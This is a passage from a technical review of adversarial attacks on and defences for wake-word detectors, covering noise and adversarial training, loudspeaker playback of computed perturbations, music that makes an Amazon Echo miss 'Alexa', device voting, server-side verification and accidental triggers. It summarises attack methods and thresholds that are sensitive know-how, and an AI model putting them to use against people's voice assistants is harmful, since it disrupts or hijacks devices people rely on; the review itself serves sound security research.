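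### What a fair baseline needs

The apparent benefit of perturbed copies depends on how well the comparison detector was trained. In the experiments of Wang, Wan and colleagues, a detector trained with noise, SpecAugment and perturbed copies missed 31 percent fewer keywords at 20 decibels than one trained on clean recordings alone. It missed 1 percent fewer than one trained with noise and SpecAugment but no perturbed copies. Wang, Sun and Xie describe their 2019 baseline only as normal training with the usual loss, so added noise might have produced some of their 31.9 percent improvement.

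Training with added noise can greatly reduce errors. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, Baranger and Maison (2025) trained 40 networks of different sizes on *Speech Commands*, with and without recordings of engines, explosions and gunshots mixed in. The table gives the error rate of the best network that took mel spectrograms as input. In the noisy tests, the noise was 5 decibels below the speech.

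| Test | Trained on clean speech | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Noise similar to the training noise | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| New recordings of the same types of noise | 15.0% | 5.5% |
| Noise from another collection | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Speech from another collection, Common Voice | 2.8% | 5.4% |

Noise training removed half to two thirds of the errors in noise, more than any of the adversarial methods did for keyword spotters. It also nearly doubled the errors on Common Voice, whose speakers were not in the training data. A test that varied only the noise would not have shown this increase. Wang, Wan and colleagues avoided this problem by testing with both new types of noise and new accents.

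A fair comparison must also account for computation. With eight-step PGD, each recording needs eight passes through the network to make the perturbed copy and two to train on the pair, ten times as many as ordinary training. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) cut the training of Xie, Tan and colleagues' image method to 15 passes through the data, to match the computation of ordinary training, and the method's accuracy dropped severely. A manufacturer may not mind the extra computation, because it trains the detector once and the finished network runs no slower. But a researcher who wants to know whether adversarial perturbations themselves help should train the baseline for as long and give it random perturbations of the same size, as Sun and colleagues did.

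Kurakin and colleagues suggest why the gain shrinks as the baseline improves. They think adversarial training mainly prevents overfitting, so it helps when labelled data are scarce and can hurt when the network already underfits its training set. Noise and SpecAugment also reduce overfitting, leaving less for perturbed copies to prevent. This explanation fits the tiny gain at 20 decibels better than the 16 percent gain at 10 decibels, where the copies seem to provide a benefit that augmentation did not.

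Training a model to withstand attacks often makes ordinary errors more common. *TransferBreaker* (October 2026) reports a word error rate of 18.9 percent on untouched speech for its adversarially trained recognisers, compared with 16.4 percent after fine-tuning on clean speech. Under its basic attack, the rate was 27.8 percent, compared with 42.8 percent for standard adversarial fine-tuning. *Towards stable AI systems for Evaluating Arabic Pronunciations* (2025), which trains a classifier of spoken letters with PGD, also evaluates it by accuracy under attack. Wang, Wan and colleagues chose a perturbation size of 0.2 because it gave the best results on ordinary queries, and they did not attack the finished detector. A manufacturer that also wanted resistance to attacks might have to choose a larger perturbation and accept more missed keywords.

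## Evidence from loudspeaker playback and commercial devices

When an attacker plays a perturbation through a loudspeaker, the detector receives different samples from those in the file. Playback can cause many errors even without an attack. In *AudiDoS* (Gong, Ramos and colleagues, 2019), a classifier of 35 *Speech Commands* words running on a laptop misclassified 3 percent of unperturbed clips loaded directly from files, 20 percent when a portable speaker played them 30 centimetres away, and 37 percent when a phone did.

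### Between the file and the decision

A loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies better than others, walls and furniture add echoes, and the microphone also picks up any other noise in the room. Engineers describe the echoes with a room impulse response h, the sound that would reach the microphone if the loudspeaker emitted a single click. For a signal s, the microphone receives the convolution

r(t) = (s ∗ h)(t)

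The response h is different for every room and every placement of the loudspeaker and microphone.

The damage to a perturbation depends on whether it comes from the same loudspeaker as the speech. Let X and D be the Fourier coefficients of the speech and the perturbation at one frequency. If one file contains both and the echoes fade within a single frame, the room multiplies both by the same number H. The perturbation then changes the log energy by

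ln|H(X + D)|² − ln|HX|² = ln|X + D|² − ln|X|²

H cancels, so the change is the same as in the file. But in a real room, echoes usually last much longer than a 25-millisecond frame, so earlier sound adds energy to bands that were quiet in the file. A waveform step has most of its effect in those bands. If it doubles a band's energy from 100 to 200, the natural logarithm rises by 0.69. If echo and noise add another 900, the energy goes from 1,000 to 1,100 and the logarithm rises by only 0.10.

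If the user speaks live, the phases of the speech and the perturbation no longer match. A perturbation with a tenth of the speech's amplitude raises the energy by 21 percent when in phase, but by only 1 percent on average when the phase is random. To suppress a live speaker's wake word, an attacker therefore needs a much louder sound or one whose effect does not depend on phase.

FGSM does not account for any of these obstacles. It uses the gradient at one recording, so it assumes exact timing and no echo or added noise. It also assumes that the attacker has the detector's parameters and that no second model checks the result. Averaging the gradient over many simulated rooms would account for echoes, just as averaging over several time offsets would account for uncertain timing, and the attack would still take a single step.

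Gong and colleagues designed a single noise to disrupt any word at any moment. They optimised it over many steps, repeatedly shifting it in time, to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible and so mask the useful features. In tests on files, the classifier got 75 percent of clips wrong when the noise and the word were aligned and 63 percent when they were not. The table gives the error rates with the noise limited to an amplitude of 0.01. The playback tests used 100 clips, with the noise played from a second phone beside the laptop.

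| Added noise | Words from files | Words from a phone | Words from a portable speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 37% | 20% |
| Random | 22% | 37% | 36% |
| Calculated | 75% | 68% | 72% |

With the portable speaker, the calculated noise added 52 percentage points to the error rate, compared with 16 for random noise, so much of its effect survived playback. But Gong and colleagues had the classifier's parameters, and the classifier had no threshold and could only confuse one word with another. An attacker targeting a commercial wake-word detector has to push its score across a threshold without knowing its parameters.

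### Music that makes an Echo miss its wake word

In *Adversarial Music*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2019) attacked the wake-word detector of an Amazon Echo. They could not compute gradients on Amazon's model, so they trained a stand-in based on Amazon's published descriptions of its design. With no attack playing, the stand-in detected 91 percent of keywords in a room and the Echo detected 92 percent.

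The perturbation is a tune on a synthesised guitar. PGD adjusts the pitch and volume of each note so that the stand-in model fails to detect "Alexa" in a range of simulated rooms, while a penalty favours sounds that the speech would mask. The attack therefore controls two numbers per note instead of 16,000 samples per second, and its changes are large and audible.

A laptop played the tune while a man and a woman each said "Alexa" five times in every position, at about 70 decibels. The table shows the total results for 27 combinations of distance and angle.

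| Volume of the tune | Responses to 270 calls | FRR |
|---|---|---|
| 70 dBA | 20 | 93% |
| 60 dBA | 27 | 90% |
| 50 dBA | 62 | 77% |
| 40 dBA | 107 | 60% |

The comparison with other music is the best evidence that the calculated pattern caused the misses, rather than loudness or the sound of the guitar. With the laptop 2.3 metres from the Echo and the volume at 70 decibels, the Echo responded to 14 of 90 calls during the adversarial tune, compared with 89 of 90 during ordinary guitar music and 89 of 90 during random tunes from the same synthesiser.

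The result at 40 decibels is harder to believe. At that volume the tune has about a thousandth of the energy of the speech, yet the Echo missed 60 percent of calls. Li and colleagues report that the tune was ineffective below 40 decibels, so this large effect would have to disappear abruptly. They did not play ordinary music at the lower volumes for comparison, and all the calls came from two people.

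Timing mattered less than it would for a gradient sign step applied to the waveform. The Echo responded to none of 90 calls when the tune began a second before the wake word, and to 4 of 90 when the tune played in a loop. When the tune began a second after the wake word, the Echo responded every time, presumably because it had already detected the word.

The paper's main result is a drop in F1 score, a combination of precision and recall, from 92.5 to 11.0 percent. The lower score is based on a precision of 0.11, which would mean about eight false accepts for every correct detection, but Li and colleagues call false positives relatively uncommon. In the same test, the Echo's false reject rate (FRR) rose from 8 to 90 percent, which does not depend on how they counted false positives.

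### A vote among several detectors

In *Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants*, Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues studied false accepts and proposed a defence called EKOS. When the main assistant detects a keyword, it checks whether other devices in the room, such as phones and laptops, detected it too, and follows the majority. Each detector receives only one lower-frequency band and one higher-frequency band, and the bands and network change at random. Speech carries similar information at many frequencies, so two bands are usually enough to recognise a word. But an attacker has to perturb several bands at once and fool more than half the detectors.

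To test EKOS, Ahmed and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew all five detectors in a group. They made 90 perturbed *Speech Commands* clips with PGD and another 90 with PGD averaged over simulated rooms. In simulation, both attacks reduced accuracy to zero. When a loudspeaker played the ordinary PGD clips, individual devices classified 29 to 39 percent correctly and the majority vote 47 percent. For the clips made with simulated rooms, the figures were 34 to 49 percent and 54 percent.

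Allowing for echoes therefore made this attack slightly less effective, although Li and colleagues say their tune lost its effect without simulated rooms. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a simulated room only approximates a real one and leaves out the microphone's distortion. A simulation may help only when it is close enough to the room where the attacker plays the sound.

Gong et al., Li et al. and Ahmed et al. all used multi-step attacks, and none of them played a single-step perturbation through a loudspeaker, so their experiments don't show how FGSM would compare in playback. It might do worse, because it usually causes fewer errors on audio files. But it might also lose less of its effect in playback, since many steps can tune a perturbation too closely to conditions that the room then changes.

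Ahmed and colleagues also tested five Amazon Echo devices with clips from an earlier attack, Devil's Whisper, designed to trigger the wake word "Echo". A device 0.7 metres from the loudspeaker activated 70 percent of the time, but of the four devices 2.6 to 3 metres away, one activated 10 percent of the time and the others never did. With all five at one metre, the rates ranged from 0 to 90 percent, and a majority activated 45 percent of the time.

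The test of ordinary errors used recordings of the wake words and of phrases likely to trigger the devices by mistake, so false accepts were more common than in normal use. Amazon's models could not be changed, so the vote of all five Echos was tested without the frequency bands. The table compares this vote with the nearest Echo alone, with the internet disconnected. Precision is the share of activations that were correct.

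| Wake word | Precision, nearest Echo | Precision, vote | FRR, nearest Echo | FRR, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 61% | 74% | 1% | 12% |
| Amazon | 65% | 83% | 5% | 23% |
| Computer | 36% | 58% | 31% | 34% |
| Echo | 54% | 73% | 15% | 21% |

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that voting reduces false accepts without making the assistant less useful. This is true compared with the average of the five devices, but the nearest device missed fewer keywords than the vote for every wake word. Like voting, a stricter threshold on the nearest Echo would have raised precision but caused more misses. The experiment could not test which method gives the better balance, because Amazon's devices do not expose their scores to outsiders.

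### What a second check changes

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, gained access to the software of a first-generation Echo and found its detection thresholds. The detector gives each sound a score between 0 and 1 and normally fires above 0.57. While the device plays music or is in a call, the threshold drops to 0.43. If the score is a posterior probability, this drop is 0.56 on the logit scale, much smaller than the shift of 4.0 that one step caused in the linear example.

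After the Echo fires, a larger model on Amazon's server checks for the wake word again. Schönherr and colleagues found that Apple, Google and Microsoft also used server checks at the time. With two stages, the errors combine as follows:

final false accepts = first-stage false accepts × share that the second stage accepts

final FRR = 1 − (1 − FRR₁) × (1 − FRR₂)

Here FRR₂ is the share of keywords accepted by the first stage that the second stage rejects. If the first stage rejects 5 percent of keywords and the second rejects 2 percent of the rest, the final FRR is 6.9 percent. If an attack raises the first stage's rejection rate to 25 percent, the final FRR rises to 26.5 percent, and it would still be 25 percent with a perfect second stage.

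A second check also makes "false accept" ambiguous, because a sound can pass only the first stage or both. When the first-generation Echo falsely detected its wake word and the server rejected the sound, the device still uploaded at least one or two seconds of audio, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the server also accepted the sound, the upload could last ten seconds or more, and the assistant could act on the audio. A privacy test therefore has to count every first-stage false accept, while a test of unauthorised commands should count only sounds that pass both stages.

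The second check misses many false accepts. In experiments by Schönherr and colleagues, servers accepted about half of the accidental triggers, though Microsoft's accepted only 8 of 197. When Ahmed and colleagues reconnected their Echo devices to the internet, false accepts fell in 15 of the 20 combinations of device and wake word, and the total fell by 23 percent. The total for "Amazon" rose slightly, but a second check cannot add false accepts, so the rise probably reflects variation between runs.

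Amazon has also developed a check that ignores the wake word itself. Wang, Kumar and colleagues, in *An Audio-Based Wakeword-Independent Verification System*, crop out the half second before the wake word and the half second after it. A convolutional network reads the log energies of both pieces and judges whether somebody was addressing the device. They trained it on "Alexa" and "Echo" and tested it on "Amazon" and "Computer". It performed about as well as models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labelled examples of the new wake word. (Their training includes an "adversarial" loss, but this only discourages the network from learning which wake word it is dealing with and has nothing to do with perturbed inputs.)

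This verifier cannot reject a wrong word that someone deliberately says to wake the device, because it never receives the word. It also tends to reject genuine requests if the user pauses for a long time after the wake word or a television is on in the background. A perturbation confined to the wake word would barely change its input. If a perturbed line of television dialogue triggered the first stage, the verifier could still reject it because the surrounding speech was not meant for the device. That is only a plausible consequence of the design, since Wang, Kumar and colleagues did not test any attacks.

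Designers are still adding later checks. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) proposes one that looks for false wake-ups after speech recognition.

### Accidental activations

Schönherr and colleagues placed 11 smart speakers about a metre from a loudspeaker and played television programmes, news and read speech, using light sensors on the devices' indicator lamps to detect activations. They then replayed each suspected trigger ten times and discarded those that contained the wake word or a closely related word, such as "Alexander" for "Alexa".

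In 288 hours of English audio, 99 sounds triggered an Echo set to "Alexa", about one every three hours. Google's Home Mini had 16 triggers and Apple's HomePod had 8. Typical triggers were "a lesson" for "Alexa" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Six hours of environmental noise triggered nothing. All the triggers from the programmes were speech except a ringing phone and a car horn.

*A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) reports a search for such phrases with a genetic algorithm. The best phrase for each assistant worked every time on those that listen for "Alexa", "Hey Google" and "Hey Siri", and 70 percent of the time on Samsung's Bixby. The phrases sounded so much like the real wake words that people might also confuse them. These results are weak evidence about the assistants of 2026, whose detectors may have changed.

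### How far natural errors resemble computed ones

The researchers who ran the 2019 FGSM experiment suggested that ordinary false accepts and false rejects are a kind of adversarial example. Some accidental triggers do lie close to the threshold, as adversarial examples often do. When Schönherr and colleagues replayed accidental triggers, about a quarter of those for Amazon and Google devices worked only one to three times out of ten, while the rest worked more reliably. For the less reliable ones, tiny differences in noise or in where the frames began changed the result, so a small calculated perturbation should too.

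The typical triggers are still different phrases rather than slightly altered recordings. "A lesson" and "Alexa", for example, differ by whole speech sounds, and a listener can easily tell them apart.

Resemblance to the wake word does not explain all accidental triggers, however. Schönherr and colleagues synthesised 50,000 English words in ten voices and found 826 triggers across the assistants. They measured the difference in pronunciation between each word and the wake word by

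L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

where S, D and I count the speech sounds that one must substitute, delete and insert, s, d and i are weights, and N is the total number of speech sounds. Even with weights chosen to suit each trigger, only 255 of the 826 ranked among the 500 words closest to the wake word. *LeakyPick* (2020) used a different measure and found that 52 of 89 words that an Echo Dot mistook for "Alexa" had a phonetic distance of three or more. Some of these errors may come from peculiarities of the network that a gradient would also exploit. But such measures are crude, and a word can sound closer than its dictionary pronunciation suggests.

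For false rejects, the evidence suggests the opposite. The Echo missed one call in 90 when ordinary guitar music was playing, and 76 when the calculated tune was playing at the same volume and distance. If everyday interference often pushed the input in the direction an attacker would calculate, the two results should have been much closer.

*Generating Adversarial Samples For Training Wake-up Word Detection Systems Against Confusing Words* trains and tests detectors on confusable phrases made from parts of the Mandarin keyword "ni hao, mi ya", such as "hao mi ya". Its best system missed far fewer keywords when the test included these phrases. However, the synthesised training phrases followed the same 12 patterns as the test phrases, so the result does not show that the detector would reject phrases with other patterns.

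The extra training can also make the detector miss more keywords in ordinary speech. In a test without confusable phrases, the original detector missed 0.417 percent of keywords at one false alarm an hour. Adding spliced, synthesised and partly masked speech to the training data raised the miss rate to 3.29 percent. It fell to 0.523 percent when a second network was added to classify each recording as real or artificial and pass the result to the detector. With about 2,000 keyword recordings, that is ten misses compared with the original eight, a difference that could easily be chance.

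GraphemeAug, Google's method of synthesising near-misses from altered spellings, produces phrases such as "Hey Poogle" and "He Google". The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random keyword recording scores higher than a random near-miss, rose from 96.9 to 98.8 percent. The 61 percent improvement that Zhang and colleagues report is the corresponding fall in the share of wrongly ordered pairs, from 3.1 to 1.2 percent. AUC does not measure the change in false accepts at the threshold a device uses.

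Training on synthetic near-misses with a single edit also raised AUC on real people's recordings of confusable English phrases from 97.8 to 99.0 percent. But when Zhang and colleagues trained on synthesised versions of those English phrases, AUC on the spelling-based near-misses fell from 96.9 to 91.7 percent. With both natural and computed errors, a detector that learns to resist one kind of difficult input can remain vulnerable to another. Neither set of confusable phrases included gradient-based perturbations, so these results do not show whether the retrained detectors would resist FGSM.
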